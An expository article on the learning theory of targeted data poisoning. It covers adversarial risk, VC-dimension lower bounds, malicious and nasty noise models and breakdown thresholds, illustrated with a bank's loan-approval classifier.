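# How many corrupted training examples a targeted poisoning attack needs, and how VC dimension enters

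## What is a targeted poisoning attack, and what does a lower bound on it say?

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning system's training data. In a targeted poisoning attack, the adversary changes part of the training set so that the trained system gets one particular input, the test example, wrong. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a loan applicant who can alter some of the records on which a bank trains its approval rule. The applicant does not care how the rule treats anyone else. The bank does not know which future customer has tampered with the records, so it cannot give that customer's case extra scrutiny.

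The number of records the applicant must change depends on the total number of records and on how flexible the bank's family of possible rules is. Learning theory measures that flexibility with a whole number, the VC dimension d. If the applicant can corrupt a fraction η of the records, the lowest error any learner can guarantee is of order dη when some rule in the family is perfect. When no rule is perfect, the lowest excess error over the best rule that any learner can guarantee grows as √(dη), up to logarithmic factors.

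### The attack as a game

Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, write the attack as a game with five steps:

1. The adversary picks a distribution D over labelled examples (x, y), where x describes a case and y, either 0 or 1, is its correct label.
2. A clean training sample S of n examples and one test example (x, y) come independently from D.
3. The adversary looks at S and at the test example and changes at most ηn of the training examples. The result is a corrupted sample S′.
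4. The learner receives S′ and returns a classification rule.
5. The learner succeeds if the rule gives x the label y. Otherwise the adversary wins.

For the bank, x is an applicant's file, and y is 1 if that person would repay and 0 if they would default. An applicant who would default wants the rule to output 1. The budget b = ηn is the number of records the applicant may change, so with n = 10,000 and η = 1%, it is 100.

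Step 1 lets the adversary choose the distribution because the theory seeks guarantees that hold for every distribution, including the worst one, even though a real loan applicant doesn't choose the population of borrowers. Step 3 makes the attack targeted by letting the corruption depend on the test example x. In older models of corrupted data, such as malicious noise and nasty noise, the adversary must act without knowing x. Ordinary learning theory assumes that the training data and the test example are independent, which is no longer true once the corruption can depend on x.

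### Learning without an attacker

Suppose the bank looks only at income and approves everyone at or above some cutoff. Each cutoff gives one rule, and the set of these rules is the bank's hypothesis class. In *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) describe such a class as a form of prior knowledge, a belief that one of its rules has low error on the task.

The standard notion of success is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. A class is PAC learnable if there is a learner such that, for every ε and δ above zero, some sample size n guarantees that the learner's rule has error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ over the clean sample. The same n must work for every distribution on which some hypothesis in the class has zero error. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, extend the definition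 to poisoning by requiring error at most ε even when the adversary corrupts the training set in the most damaging way it can for each test example.

The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, determines which classes of hypotheses can be learned and how fast. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling those points 0 or 1, some hypothesis in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

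Income cutoffs have VC dimension d = 1, even though there are infinitely many of them. A single income can be labelled 0 or 1, depending on whether the cutoff lies above or below it. With two different incomes, no cutoff approves the lower one and refuses the higher one, so one of the four possible labellings is missing.

Now let the bank use income and debt, and approve everyone on one side of a straight line. These rules are the halfspaces in the plane, and they have d = 3. Take three points that do not lie on a line: some line cuts off any subset of them, so all eight labellings occur. With four points it always fails. Either one point lies inside the triangle of the other three, or the four form a quadrilateral whose diagonals cross. Label the inner point 1 and the corners 0, or label the ends of one diagonal 1 and those of the other 0, and no line separates the labels. (If some of the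 points share a line, a similar labelling does the job.)

With clean data, a learner's error falls in proportion to d/n. In the cutoff class, for example, suppose that everyone above some true cutoff income repays and everyone below it defaults, and that the bank approves anyone who earns at least as much as the lowest earner among its past borrowers who repaid. This rule errs on a new applicant only if the applicant would repay and earns less than every past borrower who repaid. The applicant is equally likely to be any of n + 1 people drawn the same way, so the chance of being the lowest earner among those who repay is at most 1/(n + 1). For a general class, Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth proved in 1994 that the one-inclusion graph algorithm has expected error at most d/(n + 1). *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal* (2022) describes this as almost the best possible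 expected error, including the constant. The "not always optimal" in its title refers to error bounds that must hold with high probability, whereas the poisoning bounds concern averages over samples. For halfspaces in the plane, 10,000 clean records give an expected error of about 0.03%.

So far we have assumed the realizable setting, in which some hypothesis makes no mistakes on the clean distribution. Real borrowers with the same income and debt sometimes repay and sometimes default, so no rule based on those two numbers is perfect. The agnostic setting drops the assumption. We then measure excess error, which is the learner's error under attack minus OPT, the lowest clean error in the class. Agnostic learning is slower even without an adversary, since the best achievable excess error on clean data is of order √(d/n).

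A learner is proper if it always returns a member of the hypothesis class, and improper if it may return something else. For example, a majority vote among several straight lines is usually not a straight line. On clean data, proper learners do not in general achieve the optimal error bound, as *Majority-of-Three* (2024) recounts, but they come within logarithmic factors of it. The distinction matters more under poisoning, because voting is a natural defence.

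### What the adversary may change

Theoretical work on targeted poisoning usually lets the adversary replace up to ηn training examples with arbitrary ones, which keeps the training set the same size. Gao and colleagues also define adversaries who may only flip labels, only add examples, only remove them, or remove some and add others. Flipping a label is a special case of replacing an example, so a learner that withstands replacement also withstands label flipping, and a lower bound proved for an adversary who can only flip labels also holds for one who can replace examples. Removing up to b examples and adding up to b others is about as strong as replacing b, except that the size of the set may change.

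A clean-label adversary may add only examples with their true labels. For example, an applicant might be able to bring in real borrowers of a chosen kind but not falsify whether they repaid.

Papers also differ in what they assume the adversary knows. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) assumes an attacker who knows the training data, the model's architecture and its parameters at every training step. It covers both arbitrary replacement and a bounded attack, in which each altered example must stay within fixed limits of the original. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu S and colleagues, 2025) studies a weaker attacker, an applicant who can only flip labels and knows the bank's hypothesis class but not its training procedure. The strong adversary in the five-step game sees all the data and knows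 the learning algorithm, perhaps including the learner's random choices.

### Adversarial risk

Write L(S)(x) for the label that learner L gives to x after training on S. The adversarial risk of L on the distribution D is

risk(L, D, n, η) = Pr [ there is an S′ that differs from S in at most ηn examples, with L(S′)(x) ≠ y ],

where the probability is over the clean sample S and the test example (x, y). The words "there is an S′" stand inside the probability, so the adversary may choose a different corruption for every test example. An untargeted adversary would have to settle on a single S′ and use it against all of them.

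Two things can go wrong for the learner, and it helps to separate them. One is the clean error, the probability that L(S)(x) ≠ y with no attack at all. The other is prediction instability: the probability that some permitted S′ changes the prediction on x, whether or not that prediction was right. Hanneke and colleagues observe that

max(clean error, instability) ≤ adversarial risk ≤ clean error + instability,

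and leave the proof to the reader. It is short. The adversary may leave S alone, so the risk is at least the clean error. If some S′ changes the prediction on x, then one of the two predictions is wrong, because there are only two labels, and the adversary can pick the sample that produces the wrong one. So the risk is at least the instability. For the upper bound, suppose the adversary wins with some S′. Either the clean prediction was already wrong, or it was right and S′ changed it. A learner with 2% clean error and 5% instability thus has an adversarial risk between 5% and 7%.

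Neither part is enough alone. A bank that refuses everybody is perfectly stable, but its rule is useless. A bank that approves everyone at or above the lowest repaid income has a clean error of at most 1/(n + 1), which is about the best a learner can do, but its rule is easy to attack. An applicant below the true cutoff can get approved by planting one record of a borrower with the same income who repaid. If 30% of applicants fall below the true cutoff, the adversarial risk is at least 30% as soon as the budget allows one change, however much training data the bank has.

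The bank does far better with a different learner for the same class, one that chooses the cutoff with the fewest mistakes on its records. Suppose an applicant's income is below the true cutoff, and the k clean records between the two are all defaults. The adversary's best move is to replace some of those k records with records of repaid loans at the applicant's income. After b replacements, the true cutoff makes b mistakes, on the planted records, and a cutoff low enough to admit the applicant makes k − b, on the remaining defaults. The attack therefore needs about k/2 replacements. With 10,000 records and a budget of 100, it works only for applicants within about 200 records of the true cutoff, which is roughly the 2% of the population just below it. An adversary who wants a good borrower refused can do the same to the 2% just above. The adversarial risk is therefore about 4%, or 4η, which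 is of order dη with d = 1.

### For every learner, some distribution

A lower bound on adversarial risk means that for every learner, some distribution and attack force the risk to at least a stated value. The distribution is chosen after the learner and can be tailored to it.

Hanneke and colleagues state their theorem for the realizable setting in the opposite order, with one distribution that is bad for every learner, but their proof starts from an arbitrary learner and then finds a labelling on which that learner does badly. The proof's order must be the correct one, because if the distribution were fixed first, a learner could ignore its data and always return the hypothesis that is perfect for that distribution, and poisoning could never make it err. Chornomaz and colleagues put the learner first in their agnostic bound. They also prove a stronger version in which a single distribution,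 still chosen depending on the learner, is bad for infinitely many sample sizes n.

The No-Free-Lunch theorem is a similar lower bound for learning from clean data. In the version that Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove, the training set covers less than half of the possible inputs. For every learner, there is then a distribution on which its error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, even though some function has no error there and another learner would find it. The theorem doesn't imply that learning is hopeless on every task. Similarly, a poisoning lower bound rules out a guarantee better than order dη that holds for every distribution, but it leaves open whether this bank's records, with this bank's learner, are easy to attack.

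Measurements on real datasets vary widely. Gupta and colleagues studied 15 public datasets. For each test point, they asked how few training labels an adversary must flip before some linear rule fits all the labels and gives that point the desired answer. Computing the exact number is NP-complete, so they computed upper and lower bounds. The average upper bound ranged from about 1% of the labels, on a set of handwritten digits, to 31%, on a set of loan applications. For one image of a 0, flipping two labels was enough for such a rule to classify it as a 4.

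Where no linear rule fits the clean data, the count includes label flips that only remove noise, which probably inflates the loan percentage. Training also may not find a suitable rule even when one exists. When Gupta and colleagues retrained on the flipped labels, the classifiers gave the desired answer for 93% of the loan applicants but only 17% of the digits, so the digits look much less fragile on this measure than the 1% suggests.

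### Breakdown thresholds, and three numbers that are easy to confuse

Robust statistics has an older measure of how much corruption an estimator can tolerate, called the breakdown point. *Breakdown Point of Robust Support Vector Machine* (2014) describes it as the largest contaminated fraction at which the estimate still gives information about the clean data. For the median of m numbers, it is ⌊(m − 1)/2⌋/m, just under one half. The median stays within the range of the clean numbers up to that fraction, but an adversary who corrupts more can move it anywhere.

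Classification has no such sudden breakdown. The probability of error always lies between 0 and 1, and under poisoning it climbs gradually with η, so we have to choose how much error counts as broken. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) does this for learning in general. Its breakdown number is the number of added points it takes to push the risk above a stated rate, or zero if no estimator reaches that rate even on clean data.

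For targeted poisoning, the breakdown threshold at error level ε is the smallest poisoning rate η at which, for every learner, some distribution and some attack push the adversarial risk above ε. In the realizable setting, the best achievable risk is of order dη, where d is the VC dimension, so for small ε the threshold is of order ε/d. In the agnostic setting, where ε is excess error, the threshold is of order ε²/d up to logarithmic factors. Raising ε from 1% to 10% raises the realizable threshold about tenfold and the agnostic threshold about a hundredfold, so a claim that learning "breaks" at 0.1% poisoning is incomplete without the error level.

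The error level is a share of test examples, and people easily mistake it for the share of training examples that the adversary controls. For the bank that picks the cutoff with the fewest mistakes, the corrupted fraction η was 1%, the corrupted count b was 100, and about 4% of applicants were open to attack. If the bank had a million records and the adversary still controlled 1% of them, the count would rise to 10,000 and the attackable share would stay at about 4%. If the adversary could still change only 100 records, the fraction would drop to 0.01% and the attackable share to about 0.04%. For the bank that approves anyone at or above the lowest repaid income, the fraction hardly matters, because one corrupted record is enough for a training set of any size.

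Gao and colleagues write the budget as a function of the training size n for this reason. A budget of √n, for example, grows without limit but shrinks to zero as a fraction of the training set. They prove that a PAC learnable class remains learnable against any budget whose fraction shrinks to zero. They also define the robustness of a single test example as the smallest number of changes to the training set that makes the learner get it wrong, or zero if it is wrong already. For a given training set, the adversarial risk at budget b is exactly the share of test examples whose robustness is at most b. Hanneke and colleagues note that some earlier theory studies raising the error on one chosen example, say from 0.01 to 0.5, but does not address how much of the test population is vulnerable.

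Experiments on neural networks show that attack success can vary widely between targets even when the average is high. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked 100 test images of planes from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. They tried to get each plane misclassified as each of the nine other classes, making 900 attacks in all, with eight training runs per attack and a budget of 1% of the training set. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks succeeded in every run, while 17% succeeded in fewer than 40% of runs. Their adversary was weaker than the one in the five-step game, since it could only make imperceptible changes to images, could not change labels, and had to produce one particular wrong class. An adversary who could replace 1% of the images outright might well succeed on some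 of the planes that resisted these attacks.

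## How much damage can an attacker do without aiming at a particular test example?

An adversary who does not know the test example can only try to raise the learner's error across the whole population. In the bank's case, this might be a rival lender who wants the approval rule to be bad in general. To force an error of 10% on every learner, this adversary needs to corrupt about 9.1% of the training data if the examples are chosen at random, and 5% if it can pick them. Both figures are the same whether the class has VC dimension d = 1 or d = 1,000,000.

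### Malicious noise and nasty noise

Leslie Valiant defined malicious noise in 1985. Each time the learner asks for a training example, it gets a clean one from D with probability 1 − η, and with probability η the adversary supplies any x with any label. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), give this adversary unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the true hypothesis, the distribution and the learner's internal state. Its only limit is that it can't choose which examples it corrupts. At the bank, this adversary would be a corrupt clerk who receives a random share η of the loan files and can rewrite them completely.

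*PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) studies an adversary that sees the whole clean sample of n examples before choosing which ones to replace. The number it may replace is drawn from a binomial distribution with mean ηn, which for large n is nearly the same as a fixed budget b = ηn. The nasty adversary therefore has the same powers as the targeted adversary, except that it doesn't know the test example.

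*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) separates noise from poisoning by whether the corrupted examples are determined by chance or chosen by an adversary with a limited budget. By that criterion, nasty noise is a form of poisoning, so its name is a little misleading.

### Two hypotheses that produce the same data

Both limits come from what Kearns and Li call the method of induced distributions. Suppose 90% of the bank's applicants earn 60,000 a year and the other 10% earn 30,000. The high earners all repay. The low earners either all repay or all default, and the bank has to find out which. A cutoff of 20,000 makes no errors if they repay, and a cutoff of 45,000 makes none if they default. Any rule that is wrong about the low earners has an error of at least ε = 10%.

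Under malicious noise, the clerk turns every file he receives into a low earner with the wrong outcome. True records of low earners then make up a share (1 − η)ε of the data, and false ones make up a share η. The two shares are equal when

(1 − η)ε = η, that is, η = ε/(1 + ε).

For ε = 10% this is 1/11, or about 9.1%. Out of 11,000 records, 9,000 describe high earners who repaid, 1,000 are true records of low earners, and 1,000 are false records of low earners. The bank sees low earners repaying half the time, whichever case is real. More records do not help the bank, because they come from the same mixture. If a learner is right about low earners with probability above one half in one case, it must be wrong about them with probability above one half in the other. If the clerk controls more than 9.1% of the files, he leaves the extra ones unchanged.

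The nasty adversary needs fewer changes. It flips the outcome on each low earner's record with probability 1/2, so the outcomes are coin tosses in both cases. A record belongs to a low earner with probability ε, so the adversary alters it with probability ε/2. The number of altered records is binomial with parameters n and ε/2, which is what nasty noise at rate η = ε/2 permits. For ε = 10%, the threshold is 5%, or about 500 changes in 10,000 records. Bshouty and colleagues state the equivalent limit that no algorithm can guarantee an error below 2η on any non-trivial class.

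The nasty clerk needs fewer changes because he chooses which files to change. Each change removes a true record of a low earner and adds a false one. The malicious clerk gets mostly high earners' files, so most of the true low-earner records stay in place.

The nasty attack changes only labels. If the clerk could change only the labels of randomly chosen files, the attack would fail for any η below one half, because only a share η of the low earners' records would be wrong and the majority would still be right. Diochnos gives the general result that learning remains possible at every rate below one half when the label changes fall at random positions, though the sample size grows as 1/(1 − 2η)². Choosing whose labels to flip therefore lowers the breakdown threshold at 10% error from one half to 5%.

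### Where the VC dimension enters

The argument needs two hypotheses that agree at one point and disagree at another. Practically every class of interest contains such a pair, so the thresholds apply to both income cutoffs and large neural networks. A richer class is no easier to attack, as shown by a short calculation about empirical risk minimisation, which picks the hypothesis with the fewest mistakes on the corrupted sample.

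Under nasty noise with budget ηn, the true hypothesis is wrong only on corrupted examples, so it makes at most ηn mistakes on the corrupted sample. The learner's chosen hypothesis makes no more than that. On the original clean sample, the chosen hypothesis can therefore be wrong on at most ηn of the examples the adversary changed and at most ηn of the rest, or 2ηn in total. If n is large enough compared with d, the share of mistakes on the clean sample is close to the true error for every hypothesis in the class at once. So the learner's error is at most about 2η, which matches the lower bound. Under malicious noise, a similar count gives at most ηn mistakes among (1 − η)n clean examples, a share of η/(1 − η), which also matches the lower bound.

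The dimension appears only in the words "large enough". Bshouty and colleagues proved that for any class of finite VC dimension, and any ε above 2η, a number of examples polynomial in 1/(ε − 2η) and the usual parameters is sufficient. For malicious noise, Cesa-Bianchi, Dichterman and colleagues, in *Sample-efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* (1999), proved a lower bound on the sample size. If the noise rate is a distance Δ below the threshold ε/(1 + ε), every learner needs at least on the order of

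ε/Δ² + d/Δ

examples, up to logarithmic factors. With ε = 10% and η = 8%, the two terms are about 840 and 92d. At η = 9%, just under the threshold, they are 121,000 and 1,100d. A class with a large d needs far more data to get close to the threshold, but the threshold stays where it is.

Kearns and Li found one setting in which a higher VC dimension lowers the noise rate an attacker needs. Suppose the learner sees only examples labelled 1, as a bank would if it kept files only on borrowers who repaid, but must have error below ε on each of the two labels. Take t points and t hypotheses, where each hypothesis labels a different point 0 and the rest 1. A class of VC dimension d contains such a family with t about as large as d. The clean data include t − 1 of the points, each with probability ε/(t − 1), and the adversary supplies the missing point equally often. The learner then sees all t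 points equally often and cannot tell which one is false. If the learner must succeed with probability above 1 − 1/t, a noise rate just under ε/(t − 1) is enough to prevent this, which is about 1% for ε = 10% and t = 11.

This is close to a targeted attack. In the proof, every test example labelled 0 is at the point the adversary planted, so the adversary in effect knows the test example in advance.

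### One corrupted set for all test points

In the ordinary untargeted setting, one corrupted set S′ has to serve for all test examples, so the choice of S′ moves outside the probability in the formula for adversarial risk:

untargeted risk = average over S of [ max over S′ of Pr( L(S′)(x) ≠ y ) ],

where the probability is over the test example (x, y). This can never exceed the targeted risk, since the targeted adversary could always use the best untargeted S′ and ignore the test example.

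The bank that picks the cutoff with the fewest mistakes shows how a gap arises between targeted and untargeted risk. With 1% of its records corrupted, its targeted risk was about 4%, because an attacker could target anyone among the 2% of applicants just below the true cutoff or the 2% just above it. An untargeted attacker must settle on one training set, which moves the cutoff either up or down, so only 2% of applicants, or 2η, are misclassified.

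An income cutoff can move in only two directions, but in a richer class the small region where the learner errs can move to many more places, and a targeted adversary can move it to wherever the test example is. With any one corrupted training set, the learner still errs on at most about a 2η share of examples, but the error regions from different corrupted sets can together cover a share of order dη.

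### Hypotheses that flip coins

The limits so far assume that the learner's final rule gives each x a fixed label. If the bank instead approves each low earner with probability 1/2, its error in the example above is 5% whether low earners repay or default, while either fixed rule risks an error of 10%. Kearns and Li's argument for the ε/(1 + ε) threshold fails for this random rule, although they remark that their results also hold for hypotheses that flip coins.

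Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed that with such hypotheses no learner can achieve error below ½ · η/(1 − η) under malicious noise. With a sample size linear in d, they achieved 6/7 of η/(1 − η). *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) closed the gap with a learner that reaches ½ · η/(1 − η). Under nasty noise, the same learner has error 3η/2, which is also the best possible for a learner that must work for every distribution. A learner that knows the distribution of x can lower this to η. In all these cases, a sample of order d/t² brings the error within t of the limit.

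At an error level of 10%, coin flipping raises the malicious threshold from 9.1% to 16.7%. It raises the nasty threshold from 5% to 6.7%, or to 10% if the learner knows how applicants' incomes and debts are distributed. None of these thresholds depends on the VC dimension.

The bank would have to use improper rules. Blanc's learner for malicious noise mixes majority votes of up to seven hypotheses, and he proves that random mixtures of the class's own hypotheses can't reach the limits, even for some classes with d = 1. But the bank might not have to flip coins in practice. Coins matter only when a single x has a large share of the probability, as the income of 30,000 does in the example. If no two applicants have the same file, the bank can flip a coin once for each possible file, record the results as a fixed rule, and get about the same error.

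### Is nasty noise harder than malicious noise?

With unlimited computing time, the two models differ by a factor of about two. But picking the hypothesis with the fewest mistakes can be very slow, and fast algorithms might cope with random corruption but not with chosen corruption. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* that this depends on whether the learner must work for every distribution.

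If a learner must work for every data distribution, malicious and nasty noise are essentially equivalent. A fast learner with error ε under malicious noise at rate η can be turned into a fast learner with error about ε(1 − η) + η under nasty noise at the same rate. For fixed rules, the best possible error under malicious noise is η/(1 − η), and the conversion turns this into 2η, the best possible error under nasty noise. Blanc's later results show that no general conversion can have a smaller overhead.

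If the learner only has to work for one known distribution, the gap between malicious and nasty noise can be arbitrarily large. For any factor r, Blanc and colleagues construct a class that a fast algorithm learns to high accuracy under malicious noise at some rate η, while no fast algorithm reaches 51% accuracy under nasty noise at rate η/r. The proof relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. The successful algorithm learns about the adversary from contradictions. If the same x appears with both labels, the adversary must have supplied at least one of the two examples. A nasty adversary can overwrite the true example with the false one and leave no contradiction. For algorithms that ignore contradictory pairs, the gap shrinks to a factor of two in the noise rate.

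The usual way to make a learner more reliable is to train it several times and keep the hypothesis that does best on held-out data. This can fail against a nasty adversary, which sees the training and held-out data together and can corrupt the held-out data to favour a bad hypothesis. In the same work, Blanc and colleagues give a different procedure that works but needs a larger sample.

### Datasets that resist untargeted attacks

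The thresholds come from a worst-case distribution, and attacks may do much less damage on real data. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested four leading untargeted attacks on linear classifiers with no defences. The attacks could only add examples, up to 3% of the size of the clean training set. On any given dataset the four attacks performed about equally well, but results differed enormously between datasets. For linear support vector machines (SVMs), test error rose by less than 4 percentage points on distinguishing handwritten 6s from 9s, or 1s from 7s. It rose by about 9 points on pictures of dogs and fish, and by over 30 points on the Enron emails, a standard test for spam filters.

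Suya and colleagues worked out the best possible attack for certain Gaussian distributions. It does little harm if the two classes lie far apart and vary little, and the adversary can choose from only a small range of poison points. These properties also largely explain the pattern in the real datasets. The error before the attack poorly predicts how vulnerable a dataset is. When Suya and colleagues removed the 3% of Enron emails closest to the decision boundary, the remaining data were still highly vulnerable. The attacks were ineffective on Adult, even though linear classifiers make many mistakes on it without any poisoning.

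The limits above apply to a learner that minimises training mistakes, so they don't rule out a rise of 30 points from 3% poison in an SVM. An SVM minimises the hinge loss, which grows the further an example lies on the wrong side of the boundary, so a few extreme poison points can outweigh many ordinary emails. If a learner picked the linear rule with the fewest training mistakes, 3% poison could raise its error to at most about 3 points above that of the best linear rule, apart from sampling error. Finding the rule with the fewest training mistakes is computationally hard in general, which is one reason people use SVMs instead.

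### Attacks that aim at a chosen model

Some attackers start from the model they would like the victim to end up with and look for poison that produces it. A simple count shows that this can take a lot of poison. Suppose the learner minimises its total loss, and the target model has a higher loss on the clean data than some alternative. The poison has to make up the difference, so the number of added examples is at least

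(clean loss of the target − clean loss of the alternative) / (the most by which one example can favour the target).

If the learner's loss is the number of mistakes, one added example can favour the target rule by at most 1, so the adversary must add at least 500 examples to install a rule that makes 500 more mistakes on the clean data than the best rule does. With the hinge loss, one example can favour the target by much more, which makes the bound correspondingly weaker.

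Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, use gradients to derive a threshold that also applies to models whose training may not find the lowest loss. They started from two attacks on logistic regression, using a standard set of handwritten digits. A poisoning attack with 3% added data changed the model's parameters a great deal but lowered accuracy by only 2.8 points. Overwriting the parameters directly, with a change about a fifth as large, lowered accuracy by 22.6 points. Lu and colleagues wanted to know whether the poisoning attack was badly designed or whether no poison could produce such parameters.

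Training can settle on parameters w only if the average gradient of the loss at w, over clean and poisoned data together, is zero. Let g be the average gradient at w on the clean data alone. The inner product ⟨w, g⟩ measures how strongly the clean data push the parameters away from w along the direction of w. In logistic regression, a single poison example can push back by at most about 0.28, however extreme it is, so the ratio of poison to clean data must be at least ⟨w, g⟩/0.28.

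If the attacker wants a model that gives every clean example a score of 2 in favour of the wrong label, ⟨w, g⟩ is about 1.76, and the attacker needs more than six poison examples for every clean one. Least-squares regression has no such threshold, because an extreme example can have an arbitrarily large gradient, so any positive share of poison can be enough. Lu and colleagues also refined an existing attack and found that it could efficiently produce a given target model once the share of poison was above the threshold.

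These bounds apply to one target model at a time. An attacker who only wants a high error can choose whichever high-error model requires the fewest poisoned examples.

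## Why can an attacker with one target succeed with about a 1/d share of the data?

An adversary who knows the test example only has to spoil the training data that bear on it. In a class of high VC dimension, those data can be a small part of the whole, because the class can treat many kinds of input separately. Hanneke and colleagues turned this into a lower bound for the realizable setting. For any non-trivial class of VC dimension d, any corrupted fraction η and any learner, there is a distribution that some hypothesis in the class fits perfectly, and on which the learner's adversarial risk is at least

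min(ηd/32, 1/100).

"Non-trivial" excludes only a few degenerate classes, described below. The bound holds for every training size n ≥ 1/η, that is, whenever the adversary can change at least one example.

### One common group and many rare ones

Suppose the bank knows only which of ten occupations an applicant has, and will consider any rule that approves or refuses applicants by occupation. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such rules. They can label the ten occupations in every possible way, so the occupations form a shattered set and d = 10. Suppose also that within each occupation either everyone repays or everyone defaults, so one of the rules is perfect.

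Now suppose nine of the ten occupations are rare, each held by a share η/2 of the applicants, and everyone else has the tenth. If the adversary can change η = 1% of 10,000 records, that is 100 records, while each rare occupation has 0.5% of the applicants, or about 50 records. If beekeeping is one of the rare occupations, a beekeeper who would default can change every beekeeper's record to show a repaid loan, using only about half of the allowed changes.

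After the attack, the bank sees about 50 beekeepers who all repaid, just as it would if beekeepers really did repay and nobody had touched the data. The other nine occupations' records are intact, but they don't help, because the class allows beekeepers to repay or default regardless of what the others do.

The same attack works on any applicant in the nine rare occupations, who make up 4.5% of all applicants. It fails on applicants in the common occupation, because 100 changes cannot outweigh more than 9,000 true records.

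### The proof, with its constants

For a general class with d ≥ 2, the proof uses a set of d points that the class shatters. Each of d − 1 points has probability η/2, and the last point has the remaining probability. An independent fair coin toss decides each point's true label. Every labelling is realizable because the class shatters the set. Hanneke and colleagues show that the risk, averaged over these random labellings, is at least η(d − 1)/16. At least one labelling must therefore have at least this much risk, and it gives the distribution in the theorem.

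The calculation has three steps:

1. The test example x is one of the rare points with probability η(d − 1)/2.
2. A given rare point appears ηn/2 times in the training sample on average. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative exceeds twice its average with probability at most 1/2. So x appears at most ηn times with probability at least 1/2, and the adversary can then rewrite all its labels.
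3. When the adversary can do this, it has two samples to choose from, one in which every copy of x has label 0 and one in which every copy has label 1. Neither sample contains any trace of the true label. With probability at least 1/2 over the true label, one of these samples makes the learner err with probability at least 1/2.

For the last step, consider the probability that the learner, which may be randomized, answers 1 on x after training on each of the two samples. If both probabilities are at most 1/2, the learner errs with probability at least 1/2 when the true label is 1, which happens half the time. If both are above 1/2, the same is true when the label is 0. If only one is above 1/2, the adversary can choose the sample based on the true label, so that the learner errs with probability at least 1/2 for either label.

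Multiplying the factors gives

η(d − 1)/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = η(d − 1)/16,

and since d − 1 is at least d/2 when d ≥ 2, this is at least ηd/32.

A learner that follows the records whenever they all agree falls under the last case and errs every time the attacker can corrupt enough records to carry out the attack. To do better, it has to ignore the records of the rare groups and guess, which still makes it wrong half the time.

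The coin tosses for the true labels must be independent. If the labels followed a pattern, the bank might work out the beekeepers' label from the occupations that the adversary left alone. Chornomaz and colleagues point out the same risk in the agnostic version of the problem and also avoid it by randomising.

The labelling depends on the learner, but the shares of the occupations don't. So the bound still applies if the bank knows exactly how common each occupation is, how large the adversary's budget is and how the attack works. It also applies to learners with unlimited computing time. More data of the same quality doesn't help, because a million records would include about 5,000 beekeepers and the adversary could change 10,000 records.

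For a given learner, the worst labelling may change with the training size n, but there are only 2^d labellings, so at least one must be bad for infinitely many n. The bank can't count on the problem going away as it collects more records. Chornomaz and colleagues use this pigeonhole argument for their agnostic bound, and it applies here unchanged.

### How loose the constants are

Hanneke and colleagues did not try to optimise the constants, and their bound of ηd/32 is very conservative. In the example with ten occupations and η = 1%, it guarantees a risk of only 0.31%. Two of the factors of 1/2 are largely unnecessary there. The number of beekeepers in 10,000 records has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of about 7, so it almost never exceeds 100, but Markov's inequality only shows that the probability of this is at most 1/2.

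The other improvement comes from a simpler attack, in which the adversary labels every copy of x as 0, whatever its true label. If the learner then answers 1 with probability p, it errs with probability p when the true label is 0 and 1 − p when it is 1. The average over the two true labels is exactly 1/2, whereas the case analysis gave only 1/4. With both improvements, every learner has a risk of at least about 2.25% for some labelling, half of the 4.5% of applicants in rare occupations.

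The adversary can also make fewer changes by flipping each label at x with probability 1/2, as the nasty adversary does in the untargeted setting, instead of rewriting them all. The labels at x are then uniformly random whatever the true label is, and the attack changes only half the copies of x on average. Each rare group can now have a share of nearly 2η instead of η/2, and for large n the risk the adversary can force approaches η(d − 1), or 9% in the example.

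The conservative constant in the lower bound widens the gap between that bound and what learners can achieve. Hanneke and colleagues also construct a learner whose risk is at most 42ηd, which is 1,344 times their lower bound. With the attack that needs fewer corrupted examples, the factor falls below 50 for d = 10 and large n. Either way, the best achievable risk is proportional to ηd, but the constant is not known precisely enough to set a poisoning budget for a real system.

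### Classes with d = 1, and the cap of 1/100

The construction above needs one common point and at least one rare one, so it does not work directly when d = 1. For that case, the proof uses the condition that the class is non-trivial, meaning that it contains two hypotheses that agree at some point and disagree at another. The distribution puts probability 1 − η/2 on the point where they agree and η/2 on the point where they disagree, and one of the two hypotheses, chosen at random, is the truth. The rest of the proof is unchanged and gives a risk of at least η/16.

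Income cutoffs are non-trivial, as the cutoffs of 20,000 and 45,000 in the untargeted attack showed. If low earners make up only a share η/2 of applicants, an adversary who targets one of them can usually rewrite every low earner's record.

Any class with at least three hypotheses is non-trivial, which includes every class with d ≥ 2. The exceptions are a class with a single hypothesis, where there is nothing to learn, and a class containing only a hypothesis and its opposite. In the second case, a clean example at any point shows which hypothesis is true, so a majority count over the whole training set withstands any η below one half. Knowing the target doesn't help the adversary, because no small part of the data determines the prediction on it.

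Hanneke and colleagues prove the lower bound of ηd/32 for budgets η up to 0.32/d, where it reaches the cap of 1/100. An adversary with a larger budget can leave part of it unused, so the risk is still at least 1/100.

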